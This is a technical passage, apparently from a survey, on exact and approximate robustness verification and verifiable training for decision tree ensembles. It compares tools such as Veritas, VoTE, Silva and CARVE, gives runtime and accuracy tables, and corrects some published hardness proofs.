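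Veritas, from Devos and colleagues, searches the leaf graph with a variant of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A state in the search is a clique with one leaf from each of the first few trees. To estimate the lowest score that a state can lead to, Veritas sums the values of the leaves chosen so far and the lowest value among the overlapping leaves in each remaining tree. This estimate is never too high, and Veritas always extends the state with the lowest estimate, so that estimate is a sound lower bound on the score throughout the search.

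In the four-tree example from the discussion of the multi-level method, each tree outputs 2 or −3, and the l_1 radius is 0.3. If the search discards combinations outside the radius, the bound starts at −12 and rises to −7 after the first tree, −2 after the second and 3 after the third. The search can then stop with a certificate, without assigning a leaf to the fourth tree. The multi-level method had to merge all four trees to reach the same bound.

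Veritas can also give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. The search then reaches complete combinations sooner, and each one gives an actual input whose score is an upper bound on the lowest score.

These methods differ in the norms they support:

| Method | Norms in the published version | Extension to other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | l_0, l_p for whole-number p, l_infinity | the same weights work for fractional p |
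| Silva | l_infinity | none published with the tool |
| VoTE | l_infinity for robustness | let the check pass any piece that lies outside the l_p ball |
| Veritas | l_infinity for robustness | discard any clique whose common box lies outside the l_p ball |

*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) argues that Silva cannot represent realistic attackers because it is restricted to l_infinity. The extensions for VoTE and Veritas use the distance test that Wang and colleagues added to the clique method.

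### How long exact verification takes

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE and Silva on the same MNIST digit models, with pixel changes below one grey level and a 60-second limit per image. The running times cover the whole test set on one processor core.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Time, Silva / VoTE | Memory, Silva / VoTE | Undecided images, Silva / VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 5 | 7 s / 3 s | 254 MB / 65 MB | 0 / 0 |
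| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 1,680 s / 1,234 s | 52.7 GB / 67 MB | 9 / 6 |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 s / 7,860 s | 51.3 GB / 68 MB | 91 / 84 |
| Boosted trees | 75 | 5 | 2 s / 2 s | 69 MB / 68 MB | 0 / 0 |
| Boosted trees | 150 | 10 | 7,745 s / 6,795 s | 34.6 GB / 231 MB | 73 / 68 |

Doubling the forest from 25 to 50 trees made VoTE about 400 times slower. Average runtimes are a poor guide to the time a typical image takes, because in the forest of 75 trees, the 84 undecided images account for about 5,000 of VoTE's 7,860 seconds.

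*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports more recent solving times for the mixed-integer program, solved with the open-source solver SCIP on a single core. The experiment covered six datasets, with test sets of about 36 to 2,000 inputs and up to eight training methods per dataset. Verifying a whole test set under l_infinity took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. On each dataset, the slowest model to verify took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

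Random forests took roughly ten times as long to verify as boosted ensembles. Forests trained with the two fastest of the effective robust training methods took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, because each method also used its own tree depth and number of trees. The steep growth in verification time with depth and number of trees, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate experiment on ordinary random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. On the harder datasets, using a tenth of the trees cut verification time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

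The same encoding can be much faster or slower depending on its details. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that a plain version of Kantchelian and colleagues' program was slower for sensitivity analysis than an earlier encoding with yes-or-no variables. Their optimised version handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. Sensitivity analysis is a different problem from verifying robustness around one input, so these figures don't show how large a model a robustness verifier can handle.

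### Recent solvers that answer other questions

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, 2025) and Varshney and colleagues ask whether a model is sensitive to chosen features, such as a person's sex or age. A model is sensitive if it assigns different classes to some pair of inputs that differ only in those features. The pair can lie anywhere in the input space, and the chosen features can differ by any amount.

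This makes the problem hard even for stumps. Varshney and colleagues prove it NP-hard for a single chosen feature by reducing from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the given whole numbers add up to a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 8, three stumps output 3, 5 and 6 when their yes-or-no features are on, and 0 otherwise. A fourth stump tests the chosen feature and outputs −8.5 or −7.5. The chosen feature can change the class only if the other stumps add up to exactly 8, as 3 and 5 do. Around a single input, the other features are known, so a verifier only has to compare two scores.

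Varshney and colleagues also look for pairs that resemble real data, because a pair of meaningless images reveals little about a model's weaknesses. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the sensitive regions of the input space. Their tool, XCount, gives an approximate count with a stated error and confidence. They tested it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees.

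In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) search for places where a small, steady rise in one feature makes the output fall and then rise again, or rise and then fall. An admissions model has a glitch, for example, if it rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Their tool uses mixed-integer and SMT solvers. It handled most of their problems, with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, within about an hour and a half.

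Chandra and colleagues also show why a robustness violation is not always a fault in the model. They counted 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs from the ijcnn1 dataset. For 35 of them, the training data within the same radius contained both classes, so a correct model would have to change its answer somewhere nearby. For 137, the nearby training data contained only one class, and for the other 86 there were too few nearby examples to tell.

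*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether models that predict ground movement in earthquakes obey physical rules over the whole input space. Robustness on a test set does not guarantee that a model obeys any of these rules, since a violation may lie far from every test input.

### From attack to exact solver

For a single tree, or for stumps under l_0 or l_infinity, the exact polynomial algorithms are enough. For other models, the methods are best run in order of cost, and each input drops out as soon as one of them decides it:

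1. **Prediction.** Run the model on the unchanged input. A misclassified input counts as an error at every radius.
2. **Attack.** Search for a class-changing perturbation with a fast heuristic.
3. **Cheap sound bound.** Add up the worst reachable leaf of each tree, or use a coarse grid for stumps.
4. **Refined bound.** Use a finer grid for stumps, or merge more trees or run Veritas for tree ensembles.
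5. **Exact solver.** Give the remaining inputs to a complete method with a time limit.

For the second step under l_0, Kantchelian and colleagues repeatedly change whichever single feature moves the score furthest towards the other class. To avoid the slow process of trying every value of every feature separately, their program walks down each tree once per round and abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two features. The published loop ends only when the class changes, so it can run forever if no single change helps. An implementation should also stop when the score no longer improves.

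A successful attack is useful even if its perturbation is larger than ε, because the size of the perturbation is an upper bound on r*. A verifier that tests several radii should store the smallest successful perturbation found for each input. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* uses these stored perturbations to skip inputs whose answer is already known and as starting points for further checks.

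### Reporting undecided inputs

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs. The model misclassifies 30, attacks succeed on 120, the verifier certifies 800, and 50 remain undecided at the time limit. The model is robust on 80% of the test set if none of the undecided inputs is robust, and on 85% if all of them are. Its error under perturbation is therefore between 15% and 20%.

Leaving out the undecided inputs would give 800 out of 950, or 84.2%. Reporting only this figure would hide the uncertainty and treat the undecided inputs like the others, even though they are undecided because they were harder to verify.

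The interval can stay wide even with a lot of memory. Calzavara and colleagues gave Silva up to 100 GB for an MNIST model, but Silva left 168 test images undecided. They reported the model's robustness with an uncertainty of plus or minus 2 percentage points.

A report should state the time and memory limits, the number of cores, and whether the time limit refers to elapsed or processor time. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani moved from one core to 32, VoTE verified the forest of 75 trees about 27 times faster but left 95 images undecided instead of 84. They suspect that the parallel runs slowed one another down.

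### Numerical errors

A complete algorithm can still give wrong answers if its numbers differ from those of the deployed model. One source of error is the small extra distance a feature must move to get below a threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues set this distance to 10^−4, about the size of their solver's numerical tolerance. This is negligible at a radius of 0.3, but *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* uses a radius of only 1.52 × 10^−4 on a fraud-detection dataset. If a threshold lies 0.6 × 10^−4 below the input, the program would compute a distance of 1.6 × 10^−4 for crossing it, which exceeds the radius, and could falsely certify the input as robust.

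For a fixed radius, the verifier can leave out the added amount and accept a false alarm in an exact tie, as Wang and colleagues do for single trees.

Solvers also accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount, so a reported attack may have a score slightly on the original side of 0. Running the perturbed input through the deployed model reveals this. The answer "no solution exists" can't be checked this way, so for certificates it is safer to replace the 0 in the misclassification constraint with a small positive margin, which makes the solver also rule out scores just above 0.

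Precision can change the path of even an unperturbed input. Some libraries store thresholds as 32-bit numbers, while a verifier may compute with 64 bits. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If an input of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.1 are both rounded to 32 bits, they are equal and the input goes right. If only the threshold is rounded, the input is smaller and goes left. The verifier should therefore round inputs exactly as the deployed model does.

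Converting a model between tools can introduce similar differences. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that Silva's models stored leaf values as 32-bit whole numbers and VoTE's as 64-bit fractions, so they adjusted VoTE's input before comparing the tools. To check a conversion, they convert the model back and compare it with the original. Comparing the two versions' predictions on the test set is also useful.

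The radius must use the same units as the features. A radius of 1 means one grey level if pixels run from 0 to 255, but the entire range if they run from 0 to 1. Rescaling the features without rescaling the thresholds and the radius changes the verification problem. Storing categories as numbers also creates arbitrary distances between them. If a dataset codes three occupations as 0, 1 and 2, changing the first to the third is twice as large a perturbation as changing it to the second. An l_infinity radius of 0.05 allows neither change, so a certificate at that radius does not cover a wrongly entered occupation.

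## Training ensembles that are easier to verify

Training can make verification easier in two ways. Robust training raises the lowest score an attacker can reach, so more inputs are robust and a quickly computed bound is more often enough to prove it. Verifiable training restricts the structure of the ensemble so that an exact check is fast, whether or not the input is robust.

### Training against the certified bound

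Andriushchenko and Hein's robust training, which produced many of the models in the earlier experiments, minimises the worst-case loss under l_infinity. Wang and colleagues extend it to other norms. For a training input x of class y, where y is 1 or −1, the loss is exp(−s), where s is the lowest value of y·F(x + δ) over all allowed perturbations δ. Computing s exactly is NP-hard for finite p, so Wang and colleagues use the lower bound from the dynamic programming table.

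Suppose boosting adds a new stump that tests feature j at threshold b and outputs w_l below it and w_l + w_r from it upwards, while the earlier stumps stay fixed. Let D_L be the table's bound for the earlier stumps, multiplied by y, when the perturbed feature j ends up below b, and let D_R be the bound when it ends up at b or above. The bound for the enlarged ensemble is

min(D_L + y·w_l, D_R + y·(w_l + w_r)).

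In the running example with an l_1 radius of 0.8, suppose we add a stump on a fourth feature D with its threshold at distance 0.3. If the attacker does not change D, the whole budget is available for B and C, and D_L is −2. If the attacker crosses D's threshold, the remaining budget of 0.5 is enough to cross the threshold on A but not those on both B and C, so D_R is 1. The new stump's output can therefore fall by up to 3 at its threshold without lowering the worst case. Under l_infinity at the same radius, D_L and D_R are both −9, so any fall lowers the worst case.

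For a fixed feature and threshold, the total loss is convex in w_l and w_r, because exp(−min(a, b)) is the larger of exp(−a) and exp(−b). Wang and colleagues adjust the two values in turn. They find w_r by bisection and have a formula for w_l:

w_l = ½ · ln(G₊ / G₋),

where G₊ and G₋ are the total worst-case losses of the positive and negative training inputs when w_l is 0. They repeat this for every candidate split and keep the one with the lowest loss. A single table serves all thresholds on the same feature, and all features that no earlier stump uses can share one table. For the twentieth stump on MNIST, each training image thus needs at most 20 tables instead of 784.

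The radius has to grow during training. If features run from 0 to 1 and the l_1 radius is 1, an attacker can cross the threshold of any single stump from any input, so the first stump could do no better than output a constant. Only an ensemble of several stumps can be robust at this radius, because the attacker cannot cross all their thresholds without exceeding it. Wang and colleagues therefore start with a small radius and increase it as they add stumps, or as a tree grows deeper.

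### Extending the method to trees

In a deeper tree, reaching a node may already use part of the budget. If an input has to cross thresholds at distances a_1, …, a_k on the way, the radius that remains is

(ε^p − a_1^p − … − a_k^p)^(1/p).

Wang and colleagues train each node like a stump, using only the inputs that can reach it, each with its own remaining radius. No path tests the same feature twice, which makes the remaining radius simple to calculate by subtraction. For the earlier trees in the ensemble, they find each tree's worst value separately and add these values up. This is the multi-level bound without merging, so it is loose, but training can update it quickly.

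The printed formula applies only the remaining radius to the earlier trees, which can make the bound too high. Suppose an earlier tree and the root of the new tree both test feature 1 at 0.5, the input is 0 and the l_1 radius is 0.6. Entering the right branch of the new tree uses 0.5 of the radius and leaves 0.1. Under the formula, the earlier tree's threshold is then out of reach, although the attacker has already crossed it. Applying the full radius to the earlier trees would fix this. The flaw affects what training optimises, but a sound verifier can still certify the finished model.

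### What l_1 training gains and costs

Each cell below gives the error on unchanged inputs, followed by the verified l_1 error. The stump ensembles have 20 stumps for breast-cancer and 40 for the image datasets, and the tree ensembles have five trees of depth 5.

| Model and dataset | l_1 radius | Ordinary training | l_infinity training | l_1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps, breast-cancer | 1.0 | 0.73% / 95.62% | 4.37% / 99.27% | 1.46% / 35.77% |
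| Stumps, Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.5 | 5.05% / 87.5% | 9.25% / 57.05% | 12.40% / 32.20% |
| Stumps, MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 1.0 | 0.59% / 66.01% | 1.33% / 17.46% | 4.49% / 16.23% |
| Stumps, MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1.0 | 2.81% / 99.49% | 3.91% / 44.22% | 7.73% / 33.46% |
| Trees, breast-cancer | 1.0 | 0.73% / 99.26% | 0.73% / 99.63% | 9.56% / 47.05% |
| Trees, Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.5 | 4.65% / 99.85% | 7.85% / 89.54% | 18.71% / 65.18% |
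| Trees, MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.8 | 0.64% / 97.38% | 0.64% / 64.11% | 4.59% / 36.23% |
| Trees, MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.6 | 4.12% / 100% | 1.96% / 52.33% | 7.64% / 39.67% |

Training for l_1 lowers the verified error in every row, but its effect on ordinary error varies. For stumps on breast-cancer, it improves accuracy compared with l_infinity training. For stumps on MNIST 2 vs. 6, verified error falls by almost 11 percentage points and ordinary error rises by about 4. On MNIST 1 vs. 5, the stumps' verified error falls by only 1.2 points while their ordinary error rises by 3.2, a trade-off few users would accept.

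The trees lose more accuracy, likely in part because the bound is looser. Another likely reason is that Wang and colleagues trained the l_1 trees on only 5,000 images per image task to save time.

The l_infinity models in these rows were trained at radii of 0.2 or 0.3. When l_1 and l_infinity training use equal radii, they give similar results, since an l_infinity certificate also holds for l_1 at the same radius. For example, on MNIST 1 vs. 5 with both radii at 0.3, the verified l_1 error is 2.81% after l_1 training and 3.30% after l_infinity training. A separate l_1 method is useful mainly at larger radii, where l_infinity training would not work.

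Training that lowers the verified error in one norm also raises it in the other. For the 40 stumps on MNIST 2 vs. 6, l_1 training raises the verified l_infinity error at radius 0.3 from 8.69% to 15.28%.

Wang and colleagues report similar gains for l_2. For example, the error for stumps on Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.4 fell from 81.05% to 49.55%. The l_2 figures are less certain than the l_1 results for stumps, which come from an exact solver. Wang and colleagues describe the l_2 method only as "l_2 verification". If they used the grid method as printed, which subtracts distances instead of squared distances, the true errors could be higher.

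### Smoothing a stump ensemble

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* avoids the NP-hard problem by certifying a smoothed model instead of the original ensemble. If the class that the stumps choose most often under random noise has probability q above 1/2, no perturbation smaller than R can change the smoothed prediction:

| Norm | Noise on each feature | R |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | uniform between −λ and λ | 2λ(q − 1/2) |
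| l_2 | normal with standard deviation σ | σ · Φ⁻¹(q) |

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For most models, estimating q takes about 100,000 random samples per input, and the certificate holds only with high probability. With stumps, the probability table described earlier gives q exactly, because independent noise on each feature makes the feature sums g_1, …, g_d independent.

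In the running example with λ = 1, the noise crosses A's threshold with probability 0.25, and B's and C's with probability 0.3 each. The score stays positive if the noise crosses at most one of the three, which happens with probability 0.805. The smoothed model therefore has a certified l_1 radius of 0.61. The r* of 0.8 applies to the original ensemble, which is a different classifier.

An ensemble and its smoothed version can differ greatly in robustness, even with only two stumps on one feature. Suppose the stumps' sum is negative between 0.1 and 0.11 and positive everywhere else. From an input of 0, a change of 0.1 flips the original ensemble's prediction. Uniform noise with λ = 1 lands in that interval with probability 0.005, so the smoothed model has a certified radius R of 0.99. Anyone who relies on that certificate must therefore deploy the smoothed model. R is only a lower bound on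 the smallest perturbation that changes the smoothed prediction.

Training takes the noise into account as well. If an input is 0.4, the threshold is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the noisy value falls on the left with probability 0.75. The input then counts as three quarters of an example on the left and one quarter on the right. Training picks the threshold that best separates the classes under these weights and sets each leaf to the weighted share of its examples that are positive.

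The method can also handle categorical features, to which it adds no noise. It finds the categorical changes that move the score furthest, as in the l_0 algorithm for stumps, and shifts the distribution of scores by their total effect before computing q. The resulting certificate covers changes to a limited number of categorical features together with an l_p perturbation of the numerical features.

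### Why separated thresholds make attacks independent

Calzavara and colleagues instead restrict the ensemble to be large-spread, which means that if two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds on it are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart.

As noted for the multi-level method, this spacing means that changing a feature can affect at most one tree, because two thresholds within ε of the same value are at most 2ε apart. Every perturbation therefore splits into parts that use different features, one part for each tree it affects. Conversely, an attacker can combine the smallest attacks on several trees without interference. For finite p, the p-th power of the combined attack's size is the sum of the p-th powers of the individual sizes.

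This would prevent the problem in the earlier three-tree vote, where the first two trees, with thresholds at 10 and 12, were vulnerable to opposite changes to an input value of 11. If training had placed the first threshold at 7, the two thresholds would be 5 apart, more than 2ε = 4. The attacker could then reach only the threshold at 12, and counting the vulnerable trees would give the right answer.

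For p above 0, the condition depends only on ε, so for a given ε the same ensemble is large-spread under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity. Under l_0, a changed feature can cross any threshold, so if the attacker may change at least one feature, the definition requires that no two trees share a feature.

### Counting votes

For an ensemble of T trees that decides by majority vote, with T odd, Calzavara and colleagues verify an input as follows:

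1. For each tree, find the smallest perturbation within ε that makes it vote for the wrong class, if there is one.
2. If fewer than (T + 1)/2 trees have such a perturbation, the ensemble is robust.
3. Otherwise sort these perturbations by size and combine the (T + 1)/2 smallest. The ensemble is robust if their combined size exceeds ε.

The first step uses the single-tree algorithm and takes time proportional to the total number of nodes N. Including sorting, the check takes O(N + T log T) time for l_0, l_infinity and every whole-number p. Fractional p would again require comparing sums of roots.

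For example, suppose that four of five trees are vulnerable to changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, each in a single feature, and that ε is 0.5. An attacker needs three wrong votes. The three smallest changes have a combined size of 0.6 under l_1, about 0.37 under l_2 and 0.3 under l_infinity, so the ensemble is robust only under l_1.

### Adding up scores

Sorting is enough for voting ensembles because every wrong vote counts the same. In a boosted ensemble, an attacker can often choose among several leaves of the same tree, which change the score by different amounts and require perturbations of different sizes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* gives an example in which changing one feature by 1 moves the score by 0.1, while changing another by 5 moves it by 0.6. The better choice depends on what the attacker can do with the rest of the perturbation budget.

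Under l_infinity there is no shared budget, so an attacker can take the worst reachable leaf of every tree in a large-spread ensemble at once. Adding up the values of these leaves therefore gives the exact worst case in O(N) time, whereas for ordinary ensembles it gives only a crude bound.

For l_0 and whole-number p, the verifier solves a knapsack problem in which it may choose at most one leaf per tree. Let M(i, c) be the largest movement towards the other class that the attacker can achieve in the first i trees with budget c. For each entry, the program compares leaving tree i alone, which gives M(i − 1, c), with moving to each affordable leaf, which gives

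M(i − 1, c − cost of the leaf) + gain of the leaf.

Under l_0, the algorithm measures a perturbation by the number of features it changes. When p is a positive whole number, it uses the p-th power of the distance, scaled up to a whole number, which makes the algorithm pseudo-polynomial.

### Checking the hardness claims

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* also claims that verification remains NP-hard for large-spread boosted ensembles under l_0 and under l_p for every whole number p. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem with whole numbers s_1, …, s_m and target G.

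The argument for p = 1 is correct. It gives each number s_i a stump on its own feature, with a threshold at s_i, and crossing that threshold raises the score by s_i. The radius is G, and the class changes when the score reaches G. The input lies slightly above 0 on every feature, so the numbers whose thresholds the attacker can cross within the radius must add up to less than G + 1. To change the class, they must also add up to at least G, so their sum is exactly G.

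For p above 1, the paper raises the thresholds, outputs, radius and target score to the power p, but this construction fails. With p = 2, the numbers 3 and 3, and the target 4, the thresholds and outputs become 9, the radius and target score become 16, and the input is 1/3 on both features. Crossing both thresholds takes a perturbation of l_2 size about 12.3 and raises the score to 18, so the class changes even though no selection from 3 and 3 adds up to 4. The l_2 norm squares the distances again, so each feature's contribution to the perturbation no longer matches its gain in score.

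The claim itself is still true for every integer p ≥ 1. Subset sum is the special case of knapsack in which each item's weight equals its value, so the repaired knapsack reduction also applies to it. That reduction gives every stump its own feature, so the ensembles it produces are large-spread at any radius.

Under l_0, by contrast, the paper's own algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. The paper calls it pseudo-polynomial because k, the number of features that may change, could be very large. But allowing more changes than there are features makes no difference, so the table needs at most d + 1 columns. Filling each column requires looking at each leaf at most once, so the total time is O(dN).

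The l_0 proof fails because the ensemble it constructs is too large. For each number s_i, it builds a chain of s_i tests on s_i new features. A 12-digit number would need at least 100 billion tests, so the construction takes time exponential in the number of digits. Subset sum, like knapsack, is hard only when the numbers are long. The claimed NP-hardness under l_0 would therefore imply P = NP.

The abstract of the 2025 version of *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* still describes the algorithm as pseudo-polynomial for p = 0 as well as for whole-number p. With these corrections, the results for large-spread ensembles are:

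| Norm | Majority vote | Boosted sum |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | O(N + T log T) | O(dN) |
| l_p, whole-number p | O(N + T log T) | NP-complete, pseudo-polynomial algorithm |
| l_infinity | O(N + T log T) | O(N) |

### Training a large-spread ensemble

Ordinary forests rarely meet the large-spread condition. In preliminary experiments, Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees of a standard random forest violated it, because the trees reuse the same important features with nearly the same thresholds. They therefore could not obtain a large-spread ensemble just by selecting trees from a larger forest. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size is also NP-hard in general.

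Their training program instead changes the trees. It trains a forest two to six times as large as necessary, picks one tree from it at random, and then repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest features in conflict with those already chosen. Where two thresholds are too close, it lowers the lower one and raises the higher one by a random amount. These moves can create new conflicts, so it repeats the process until none remain. If it reaches a limit first, it discards the new tree. For larger ensembles, it can also divide the features into groups and train a separate part of the ensemble on each.

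This took at most 145 seconds for ensembles of 75 trees. The slowest run, with 101 trees on the webspam dataset, took about half an hour.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* modifies the training library LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold on a feature, later trees cannot use any threshold on that feature within 2ε of it. Because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, it can adapt to the thresholds that remain available.

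The condition becomes restrictive as ε grows. If features run from 0 to 1, up to 34 trees can test the same feature at ε = 0.015, but only two can at ε = 0.3. The published experiments use l_infinity radii of at most 0.03, while robust training for MNIST commonly uses 0.3. One also has to choose the radius before training, because the fast algorithms are exact only up to the radius for which the ensemble is large-spread.

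### Accuracy and robustness

The table shows l_infinity results for the largest majority-vote ensembles, which have 101 trees of depth 6, at the largest radius tested on each dataset. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. REWEMA is a malware dataset. A range means that Silva, the verifier for the ordinary forests, left some inputs undecided.

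| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Robustness improves even though training does not optimize for it, probably because one change can no longer cause errors in several trees at once. The model loses little accuracy on MNIST, but on webspam it loses 9 points of accuracy for one point of robustness. Calzavara and colleagues found that the ordinary forests for REWEMA rely on a few numerical features, while the large-spread forests use these less and depend more on categorical features, which small perturbations cannot change.

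Boosted ensembles lose much less accuracy. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* compares them with ordinary LightGBM models, again at the largest radius for each norm:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | l_infinity, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.47–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_0, 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
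| Fashion-MNIST | l_1, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_infinity, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.97 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.65 | 0.96 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_1, 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.84 |
| webspam | l_infinity, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61–0.97 | 0.96 |
| webspam | l_0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.79 |
| webspam | l_1, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.89 |

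The largest loss of accuracy is 0.03, on webspam under l_0 and l_1. Large-spread models are not always more robust, and on Fashion-MNIST under l_1 they are less robust, which the paper attributes to a smaller ensemble. For webspam under l_0, the mixed-integer solver reached its ten-second limit on more than 90% of the inputs, so the ordinary model's robustness is unknown.

### Verification times

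For the MNIST forests with 101 trees, Calzavara and colleagues' verifier CARVE checked the whole test set in 129 seconds using 0.03 GB of memory. Silva took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 GB on the ordinary forest, and failed to decide 190 images within the limit of 60 seconds per image.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* timed verification of ordinary and large-spread boosted ensembles of the same size on 500 test inputs per dataset. The ranges cover three radii per norm. Silva verified the ordinary models under l_infinity, and the mixed-integer solver verified them under l_0 and l_1.

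| Dataset | Norm | Ordinary model | Large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | l_infinity | 172–3,448 s | 3–12 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_0 | 23 s | 1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_1 | 37–74 s | 4–8 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_infinity | 1–4 s | 3–13 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_0 | 23 s | 1 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_1 | 42–157 s | 3–8 s |
| webspam | l_infinity | 216–2,142 s | 4–5 s |
| webspam | l_0 | 902 s | 2 s |
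| webspam | l_1 | 179–424 s | 4–5 s |

MNIST under l_infinity is the exception. Silva took 1 second at the smallest radius and the new verifier took 13, and they took equally long at the two larger radii. The paper doesn't clearly explain this, except to say that some instances of an NP-hard problem are easy. The l_1 times also show that the knapsack table was small enough to be practical, even though the problem is NP-hard.

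Both papers ran the older solvers only on ordinary ensembles and the new verifiers only on large-spread ones, so the speedups reflect both the restricted model and the specialised algorithm. Silva or a mixed-integer solver might be much faster on a large-spread ensemble, since fewer of its trees interact, but neither paper reports that comparison.
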